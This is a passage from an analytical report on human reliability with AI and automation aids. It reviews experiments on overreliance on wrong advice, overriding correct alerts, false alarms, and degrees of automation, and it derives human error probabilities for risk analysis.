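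Berger and colleagues also found that, on cases the AI got wrong, people with advice were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people without it. People working alone erred in about 43% of these cases (10 of every 23), so the error rate with advice was roughly 48%. This is lower than the 55% calculated from the switch rate, possibly because some people who had initially made the same mistake as the AI corrected it on a second look.

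The reanalysis also tested a way of using AI without showing anyone its advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate overall than giving people advice, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, whereas people who saw wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. In 1,000 cases with 230 AI errors, the procedure would prevent about 80 errors where the AI was right and add about 27 where the AI was wrong. An organization that is mainly concerned about undetected AI errors might reasonably reject it.

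Mishra and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. This result measures overall performance, so it can't be used to estimate how often people err when the AI's advice is wrong.

### Making people think before they see the advice

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated AI failed to recognize that ingredient in a quarter of the meals and suggested replacing a different one.

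Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give an initial answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

| Condition | Wrong ingredient, AI wrong | Agreed with the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.51 | Not reported |
| Immediate advice with explanation | 0.92 | 0.64 |
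| Forcing functions | 0.73 | 0.48 |

The forcing functions roughly halved the excess error, from 0.41 to 0.22. These figures pool all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. Because the pooled figures don't isolate the effect of committing to an answer first, an analyst should be wary of crediting the whole reduction to a procedure that only requires an initial answer.

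Overall accuracy was almost the same with the forcing functions (57%) as with immediate advice (56%), so accuracy on the meals the AI got right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. The forcing functions therefore appear to have replaced some commission errors with override errors.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people spot bad advice from an AI. About 100 people per condition classified beer or book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were less accurate on beer reviews and admission questions than people who saw only its answer and confidence, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews.

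The book reviews that the AI got wrong were mostly easy for people, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. One participant wrote that they had stopped taking the AI's advice after two incorrect answers. The error rates appear only in a graph, so calculating an HEP and its unaided baseline would require the underlying data.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports its overreliance rates in full. The participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The AI was wrong about 4 of the 20 items in each condition.

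| What participants saw | Tutors' error, AI wrong | Online participants' error, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| AI's verdict | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Written reasoning significantly increased errors after wrong advice, while highlighting did not. People spent 10 to 12 seconds on each item with written reasoning and 6 or 7 with the verdict alone. The extra time suggests they read the reasoning, but reading it evidently didn't help them find the mistakes.

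Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They found that an explanation reduced overreliance when it made a difficult check much easier. In their hardest mazes, a highlighted path showed the AI's proposed route, so people could see a wrong route cross a wall. People followed wrong advice less often with the path than without it. The path made no difference in easy mazes, which people could solve without help, and describing the route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation.

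The researchers then made the mistake even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed the wrong advice. The study's procedure implies that each person saw three wrong suggestions. On that basis, the upper limit for the HEP is 0.08 if all 45 trials are independent and 0.22 if each person counts as one trial. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't justify an HEP near zero.

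Vasconcelos and colleagues report the other effects as differences between groups in a statistical model. These are probably differences in log-odds, since some are larger than 1 and two rates can't differ by more than 1. If so, the highlighted path divided the odds of following wrong advice in hard mazes by about 6 in one experiment and 12 in another. An overreliance rate of 0.50 would drop to 0.15 or 0.08.

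These results suggest testing any explanation by whether it lets a user recognize a wrong answer with less work than solving the problem alone. Written reasoning about praise fails this test because it mainly supports the AI's verdict. The heatmaps shown to hospital clinicians may also have failed it, since they did not clearly reduce errors.

People can also mistake extra detail for confirmation. When Mishra and colleagues showed separate verdicts based on a car's photos and its specifications, people rejected wrong advice 36% of the time instead of 42%. Their behavior changed only when the two verdicts agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

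Showing an alternative answer may do less harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers were 17.4 points more accurate than unaided people on 46 questions the model got right. On 76 questions it got wrong, they were 5.3 points more accurate, though this difference could be due to chance. Yet participants who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People can therefore agree with wrong advice often without making measurably more errors than unaided people.

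### Advice from chatbots

People can often choose whether to consult a chatbot, which changes the error rate. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with reasoning problems. The project included three experiments with more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone were right about 46% of the time, and people whose chatbot gave wrong answers were right about 31%. The error rate with wrong chatbot answers is therefore about 0.69, which is 0.15 above the baseline of about 0.54 for people working alone.

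PsyPost also quotes Shaw as saying that about 80% followed wrong advice once they had opened the chat, which they did in more than half of the trials. The figures of 0.80 and 0.69 are compatible. If people opened the chat in 55% of trials and erred at the unaided rate in the rest, the error rate would be about

0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.54 = 0.68

The lower figure, 0.69, is for people who could choose whether to use the chatbot, as the physicians could with ChatGPT. It already reflects that choice, so multiplying it by the share of people who use the chatbot would count the choice twice.

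Experience with a bad chatbot may not lower the overreliance rate. In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only if they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Experiments that give feedback after each answer, as Bansal and colleagues did, may therefore underestimate errors in workplaces where nobody learns the outcome for months.

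Most experiments also require an answer, while a reviewer at work can often say "I don't know" and refer the case to someone else. That option may prevent fewer errors than expected. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to mostly wrong AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Rewarding accuracy made people seek advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

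### What a risk analyst can use

The last column shows the share of would-be-correct answers lost, (*a* − *u*) / (1 − *u*).

| Experiment | Error after wrong advice, *a* | Unaided error, *u* | Excess | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues: ten data sets | 0.48, estimated | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Buçinca and colleagues: immediate advice | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
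| Buçinca and colleagues: forcing functions | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Chen and colleagues: tutors, verdict only | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Chen and colleagues: online participants, verdict only | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Shaw and Nave: optional chatbot | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The unaided error rates are similar partly because researchers avoid tasks that everyone gets right or wrong, which leave no room to measure an effect. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers for this reason. Researchers who simulate an AI also choose which cases it gets wrong. In the meal experiment, unaided people were right more often on the meals that the AI got wrong (49%) than on all the meals together (42%). In the ten data sets, where most of the AI systems were real, unaided people were right in about 57% of the cases the AI got wrong and 73% of those it got right.

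Low stakes probably raise the error rates. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. But Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice still reduced accuracy when they paid people for correct answers, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the errors. Other features of the experiments probably lower the rates, as in the flight simulators. Participants use the aid only briefly, and it is often wrong in a fifth or a quarter of cases. An analyst therefore can't assume that the rates for paid novices overestimate those in a workplace.

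Using the novices' rates is still defensible because they overlap with professionals' rates. Most of the clinical commission rates were between 0.4 and 0.8, and with written reasoning the trained tutors erred almost as often as the online participants. Switch rates also overlap. The 20% average across the ten data sets lies between the dermatologists' 14% and the 35% for 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

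The overlap makes an HEP of 0.001 after wrong advice very hard to defend, but the two groups still aren't interchangeable. The dermatologists' error rate came mostly from difficult images, while almost half of the error rate in the meal experiment came from the advice. The tutors' results are also weak evidence about experts, since the tutors were no better than the online participants at judging praise without AI.

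Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, because the same kinds of people do the same task under both conditions. In the meal experiment, the forcing functions reduced the share of correct answers lost from 0.84 to 0.45, or by a factor of 0.54. Suppose a plant's operators misdiagnose 20% of faults alone, and wrong advice costs them 39% of their correct diagnoses, as in the first life-support experiment. If forcing functions had the same proportional effect there, the loss would fall to 0.39 × 0.54 = 0.21, and the total error rate would fall from 0.51 to

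0.20 + 0.21 × 0.80 = 0.37

The factor could be closer to 1 for operators who already diagnose faults before looking at the aid, since the new procedure would barely change how they work. The analyst should therefore find out what operators do now before applying the factor, and use a range of 0.37 to 0.51 until a simulator test narrows it.

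## Rejecting correct advice and alerts

Making people more skeptical of an aid leads them to reject more of its wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. The forcing functions in the meal experiment appear to have had both effects. In 1,000 meals, 250 of which the AI got wrong, they would prevent about 48 errors on those 250 and add about 38 on the other 750. If the AI got only 50 meals wrong and people behaved the same way, they would prevent about 10 errors and add about 48. An analyst who counted only commission errors would recommend the forcing functions in both cases.

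Rejecting correct advice is an override error. Researchers also call it disuse, under-reliance, algorithm aversion or, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, "detrimental overriding". It can be as deadly as following wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down in 1988.

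### What a dismissed alert can mean

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Some of those warnings are false, and others are true but make no difference to the patient. Dismissing a warning is an override error only if the warning was both true and important.

Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, counted all three cases at a German hospital. Pairs of pharmacists judged 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had rated severe:

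| Alert | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 112 | 17% | Potassium warning about a laxative that contains very little of it |
| True but unimportant | 430 | 66% | Warning that two drugs can raise potassium, when the patient's level is normal |
| True and important | 105 | 16% | Warning about drugs that affect heart rhythm, for a patient who needs an ECG |

A doctor who dismissed 84% of these alerts might have made no override errors, while one who dismissed 16% might have made 105. Deciding which alerts are important takes judgment, since a potassium level that is normal today may be high next week. As with the other two errors, the analyst needs to write a rule for this before counting.

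### Why most alerts for rare events are false

The share of alerts that are right, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common the event is as well as on the aid:

PPV = (*p* × *h*) / [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Here *p* is the share of cases with an event, *h* is the share of events that the aid flags, and *f* is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, studied aids that mark possible explosives in X-rays of cabin baggage. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter in which Hügli describes the experiment, one aid flagged 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags, much like equipment then in use. Its PPV was 0.3, which implies that about 9% of the bags contained explosives. At a real checkpoint the figure is 1% to 2%,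 and nearly all of those are simulated explosives that test the screeners. For 10,000 bags, the same aid would give:

| Bags with explosives | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, as in the experiment | 774 | 1,820 | 0.30 |
| 1%, as at a checkpoint with tests | 86 | 1,980 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 (invented) | About 1 | 2,000 | 0.0004 |

The aid performs equally well in every row. For half of its alarms to be true at a prevalence of 1%, the manufacturer would have to cut *f* from 20% to below 0.9% without lowering the hit rate.

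"False-alarm rate" has two meanings in this literature. In the baggage experiment it is *f*, the share of harmless bags that set off an alarm. In studies of air traffic control and computer security it is usually the share of alarms that are false, or 1 − PPV. The baggage aid has a rate of 20% by the first definition and 70% by the second.

### Error rates from medication alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

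An override error rate has to be a share of all the important alerts, including those doctors accepted, so neither percentage is one. Reviewers seldom examine accepted alerts, but the analyst can calculate a lower limit for the rate by assuming that every accepted alert was important.

In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function, and reviewers judged 204 of a sample of 289 overrides inappropriate. If the sample is representative, doctors wrongly overrode about 2,270 alerts. They accepted 899, so the override error rate was at least 2,270 / (2,270 + 899) = 0.72. The rate was higher if some of the accepted alerts were unimportant.

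The same calculation works for other studies in the review by Poly and colleagues:

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Lowest override error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 0.72 |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 97% | 88% | 0.81 |
| Drug allergy, teaching hospital | 82% | 97% | 0.14 |
| Drugs unsuitable for older people, intensive care | 2.3% | 14% | 0.02 |

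Intensive-care doctors had good reasons for most of their overrides of kidney alerts, yet they may have dismissed at least four in five of the important alerts. Most overrides of alerts about older patients were mistakes, but there were so few overrides that the error rate could be as low as 2%. These limits are rough because the reviewers judged only samples of overrides. For example, the 289 outpatient overrides came from only 35 of the 584 prescribers.

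A doctor who clicks "override" may still follow the alert's advice. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. The most common reason doctors gave, in 218 cases, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. A doctor who prescribes the drugs and then orders the recommended blood test has taken the advice. If the test never happens, the cause may be forgetting, which needs its own HEP.

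*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. But doctors can also be selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process them. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had used such a painkiller before, but only 4% of the rest. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing alert fatigue. Nobody judged whether these overrides were appropriate, and having tolerated a drug once doesn't make it safe.

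### How false alarms affect the response to true ones

The "cry-wolf effect" is a failure to respond to true alarms after too many false ones. It was strong in the baggage experiment, where the 122 professional screeners ignored about half of the true alarms for bare explosives when using the aid that flagged 20% of harmless bags.

Bare explosives have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless organic mass. If screeners ignored half the alarms on them, about 43% (0.86 × 0.5) got through despite an alarm. If every flagged bag had gone to a second search, only the 14% that the aid missed could have got through. CASRA recommends such a rule whenever the PPV is below 0.5, but considers searching 20% of all bags impractical. A second aid in the experiment flagged only 5% of harmless bags, which would make the rule practical, but it also missed 40% of the explosives.

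In air traffic control, researchers looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analyzed 495 alerts that two aircraft were on course to pass too close together. Overall, 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these were true alerts, or that responses were slower. (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, with 497 alerts from five facilities, seems to describe nearly the same data, so it shouldn't count as a second study.)

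Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so an analyst who scored every alert without a subsequent response as an override error would count errors against controllers who had already acted. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts received no response, and Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports were nuisance alerts.

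The controllers' alerts were right more often than the screeners' alarms, which may explain the different results. I think the better explanation is that controllers can check an alert against their own radar picture, while a screener looking at a bare explosive may see nothing suspicious. Wickens and colleagues' finding that controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualize is consistent with this. Neither study separates the two explanations, so an analyst should be cautious about applying the air traffic result to an aid whose alerts users can't easily verify.

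The evidence from computer security is weaker than it first looks. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) had 52 people, mostly students, decide which alarms about suspicious logins to escalate. He reports that 50% of the alarms were false for one group and 96% for the other, and that the 96% group caught nearly all the true ones. But by his count, each person in that group saw only two true alarms, one of them deliberately obvious. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), evidently a later account of the same experiment, instead reports seven true alarms and 43 false ones for that group, or 86% false.

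According to the later figures, participants dismissed 22% of true alarms in the 50% group and 31% in the 86% group. The difference was not significant, but the standard deviations give an interval for it of about −3 to 21 percentage points, so a large cry-wolf effect is still possible. Participants received no feedback and worked for less than an hour, so they had little chance to learn that most alarms were false.

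The main significant result was a fall in median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were true, from 0.80 in the first group to 0.33 in the second. This is weak evidence of a difference in behavior. Judging from the accuracy figures, both groups escalated roughly a quarter of the false alarms they saw. The second group saw more false alarms, which alone would lower its precision to about 0.33.

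### Probability matching

People sometimes respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites several experiments in which people were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and responded at about that rate.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone with no other information. If an alarm is right 30% of the time, responding to a random 30% of alarms gives the correct decision in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of cases. Ignoring every alarm would be correct in 70% of cases. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, responding to every alarm is better. A person who matches at random ignores a fraction 1 − PPV of the true alarms, so the override error rate would be 0.70 at a PPV of 0.3 and 0.96 at a PPV of 0.04.

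The screeners complied with alarms at rates close to each aid's PPV, accepting 48% from the aid with a PPV of 0.5, and 28% and 32% from two aids with a PPV of 0.3. Overall compliance can't distinguish random matching from perfect performance, because a screener who accepted every true alarm and rejected every false one would also comply at a rate equal to the PPV. CASRA reports that screeners complied more often with true alarms than with false ones, which rules out random matching. The analyst should therefore look for the response rate to true alarms and never substitute 1 − PPV for an override error rate.

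When people cannot check an alarm, they tend to obey all alarms or ignore all of them, as many of the students Schuler and Yang observed did. An average override rate of 0.7 could then mean that seven operators in ten ignore every alarm, in which case a second alarm on the same shift would add almost no protection.

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. People may also check more instead of ignoring the aid. In Schuler's meta-analysis, people checked about 5 percentage points more alarms when alarms were right 10 points less often, and the corresponding increase for silence was about 9 points. The difference between these increases was only marginally significant, and the checking data came from at most three studies each for alarms and silence. Still, a risk model shouldn't treat a drop in unchecked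 compliance as a rise in override errors, because some people who stop complying without checking will look at the evidence and respond correctly.

### Avoiding AI after a visible error

Earlier research on "algorithm aversion" found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and judge it more harshly than they do a human adviser. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 people reacted to errors by an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants watched the tool make ten attempts, then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded.

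| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected, but the bids fell by only 6 cents from the first row to the last, while the value of the chance fell by 20. People undervalued the best tool most, and they reacted too weakly to additional errors, which is not what algorithm aversion predicts. Participants may have bid low partly because they doubted their own prompts or disliked gambling. Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show the effect of the first error. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

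A bid is not a decision to reject correct advice, so these results can't supply an HEP.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) directly measured rejection in teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. Teams missed 3.9% of opportunities for help, and AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it only 82% of the time. Since they did not switch in the other 18% of these cases, the 3.9% must have a much wider denominator, and it would be far too low as a probability of rejecting correct advice. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams rejected the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

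That is close to the average rejection rate of 66% in the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed. Both figures cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. People working alone erred in about 27% of the cases the AI got right, so the override error rate for all correct advice is roughly 0.27 × 0.66 = 0.18. The dermatologists' rate was 0.30.

A stricter criterion for accepting advice reduces commission errors but increases override errors, while someone who is better at recognizing bad advice can make fewer of both. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public a target-identification task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and found that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military training may be the reason, but fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have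 differed from the public in other ways.

An organization can measure both errors in the same test by planting mistakes in the aid's output, as Stein suggests, and also auditing a random sample of the correct outputs, including those that reviewers accepted. If reviewers rejected 30 of 300 correct outputs, the override error rate would be 0.10, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.14. Auditing only the rejected outputs would not show how many correct outputs there were in total, which is the denominator the medication studies also lack.

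## Adjusting for how much of the task the aid does

Aids vary widely in how much of the task they do. An airport screening aid draws a frame on an X-ray and leaves the screener to decide what it means, while the most automated aid in the AutoCAMS life-support simulation repairs a fault as soon as the operator confirms its diagnosis. An analyst can't assume that people make errors equally often with both.

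### Stages, levels and degrees

Human factors researchers usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid's level of automation is how much of the work it does within a stage. In the third stage, for example, a low-level aid ranks every option, a medium-level aid shows the best three, and a high-level aid names only one.

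Suppose that pressure is falling in a tank because a pump has failed:

| What the aid does | Latest stage it reaches | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the pressure reading | Gathering | Finds the cause, chooses a response and carries it out |
| Displays "pump failure" | Interpreting | Chooses a response and carries it out |
| Recommends starting the backup pump | Choosing | Agrees or disagrees, and starts the pump |
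| Starts the backup pump after 30 seconds unless vetoed | Acting | Decides whether to stop it |

The degree of automation combines stages and levels. All else being equal, an aid has a higher degree if it reaches a later stage, works at a higher level within a stage or covers more stages. The table ranks aids from the lowest degree to the highest, but the differences between them have no defined size, so the fourth aid can't be called twice as automated as the second. Some pairs of aids can't be ranked at all. For example, an aid that gives one firm diagnosis does more of the interpreting than one that lists several possible causes and actions, but less of the choosing.

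### The trade-off across 18 experiments

Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to help while the aid works and do more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

They summarized each experiment with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is +1 if an outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no trend.

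| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages point in the expected direction, but the workload result is weaker than reported. Its published *p*-value is 0.056, while the published test statistic, −1.284 for 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed *p* of about 0.11.

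The meta-analysis is best known for its claim that the harm increases sharply when an aid chooses actions instead of only interpreting information. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of what the system is doing.

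Very little evidence supports the −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. One was the first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which compared an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, and one that carried out those actions once the operator confirmed them. When the researchers withdrew the aids, all three groups still diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start. The group with the most automated aid became slightly worse at keeping oxygen within its target range, while the other two groups improved. Manzey and colleagues consider this evidence weak. The drop also occurred between the aid that recommended actions and the one that carried them out, which is a different boundary from the one in the claim.

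The same experiment shows why tau can't be turned into a multiplier. The meta-analysis treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. With two aids tied and the third worse, two of the three pairs show a decline and one is a tie, so

tau = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

The result would be −0.82 whether oxygen stayed out of range for ten seconds longer or for ten minutes longer.

"Performance after a breakdown" is also hard to apply to a human error probability, because it means doing the job by hand once the aid has stopped helping altogether. People who follow wrong advice believe that the aid is still working. The meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with questionnaires and other measures. Five experiments found that situation awareness was worse with more automation, four found no effect and two found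 that it was better.

### Wrong advice at different stages

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested wrong advice more directly. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes their experiment, a simulated battle in which participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Of the other three, one ranked all the pairings, one showed the best three and one named only the best. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

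Correct advice improved accuracy, and the improvement grew as the aid did more of the choosing. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy with all three aids that recommended a choice, but not with the aid that only listed information. The drop was larger with the aids that were right 80% of the time.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people who get only information still work out the value of each option themselves, whereas people who get a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives. They advise designers to automate information gathering and analysis heavily if necessary, but high-risk decisions only moderately. Another explanation is that a wrong entry in a list is less misleading than a wrong recommendation, even to someone who pays equal attention to both.

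Their account shows the accuracy scores only in a graph. The only exact rates it gives are the 80% and 60%, which describe the aids, not the people. The experiment indicates that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong information, but an analyst cannot derive an HEP or a ratio between two HEPs from it. Crocoll and Coury found an effect in the same direction in 1990 with an air-defense task, as did Sarter and Schroeder with pilots in icy conditions.

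The AutoCAMS experiment does provide counts, and they show no such pattern. The first wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 students whose aid only gave the diagnosis (0.43), 7 of the 14 whose aid also recommended actions (0.50) and 5 of the 14 whose aid would carry out those actions (0.36). The difference between the first two groups is 0.07, with an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so recommending actions could have raised or lowered the error rate substantially.

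All three groups received the same wrong diagnosis, which may be why they erred about equally often. The recommended actions followed from that diagnosis, so a student who believed it had little reason to question the actions. In Rovira's battle simulation, by contrast, the information aid did not favor any option. The boundary may therefore matter less for an aid that already gives a single diagnosis.

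### The dispute over nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in realistic control-room simulators, doubt that the trade-off holds outside simple laboratory tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who weren't students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

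In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews as they carried out procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews worked either manually or with a computerized procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of the expected effect, and automation had no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

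*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, is a reply from the meta-analysis team, with Angelina Sebok in place of Li. It argues that the experiment was not a fair test, mainly because a valve in the plant failed to close while the aid, the procedure system, kept working. An aid that works should help people manage a plant fault, so the absence of harm is unsurprising. This objection is decisive for an analyst who needs the probability of human error *given that the aid has failed*, because the experiment doesn't measure that probability.

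Wickens and colleagues also criticize the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that the experiment had no measure of routine performance and perhaps too few crews, with eight in each condition. With so few crews, a large difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance, as it would if one of eight crews erred with manual procedures and four of eight other crews erred with automated ones.

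The operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the trade-off predicts. In the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), which appear to describe the same experiment, automation accounted for about 20% of the relevant variation in these ratings. The slides give 30% for situation awareness, but that figure comes from a test for a straight-line trend, and the figure comparable to the 20% is about 11%. The result that supports the trade-off was therefore statistically stronger than the one that contradicts it, although the ratings record operators' impressions of problems, not observed errors.

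In an earlier experiment described in the slides, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as the trade-off predicts, but had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. Judging by the test statistics, the experiment had only about six participants. One slide describes them as mostly engineers, but another lists them as licensed operators.

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that the concept of levels of automation may itself be faulty. When they tried to classify six realistic plant scenarios by level, using counts and durations of automatic activity, almost any classification was possible. They cite a US aviation report on several airlines that defined fixed levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a single scale. Wickens (2017), in *Automation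 Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that the trade-off model can be simplified or elaborated to make it more useful to designers.

Jamieson and Skraaning think the predictions may work for simple laboratory tasks that students learn in a few hours, but could mislead the designers of a power plant. Wickens and colleagues agree that the shortage of studies with real operators is a weakness, but regard the question as open. Their position seems more reasonable for automation-bias errors, because the nuclear experiments did not test what crews do when the aid is wrong. The students' results cannot replace that test. The NRC collects data from both licensed operators and novices, and sees strengths and weaknesses in each.

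Later work has not settled the dispute. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a broader definition of automation failure that includes cases where a bad sensor misleads an aid that otherwise works as designed, as the altimeter did on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. It is also uncertain whether automation reduces workload as expected in some real tasks. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies of partly automated cars had mixed results, with some finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

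### Choosing a rate for the aid's stage

An analyst should begin by writing down what the aid shows or does at each stage, and then look for a study in which an aid produced the same kind of output and failed in the same way. For commission errors, the candidates include:

| Wrong output | Error rates |
|---|---|
| Mark on an image | 0.37–0.77 (aneurysm study) |
| Named diagnosis | 0.43 (Manzey and colleagues), 0.56 (Küper and colleagues), 0.68 (Tsai and colleagues) |
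| Recommended action | 0.40 (Layton and colleagues), 0.50 (Manzey and colleagues), 0.65 (Skitka) |
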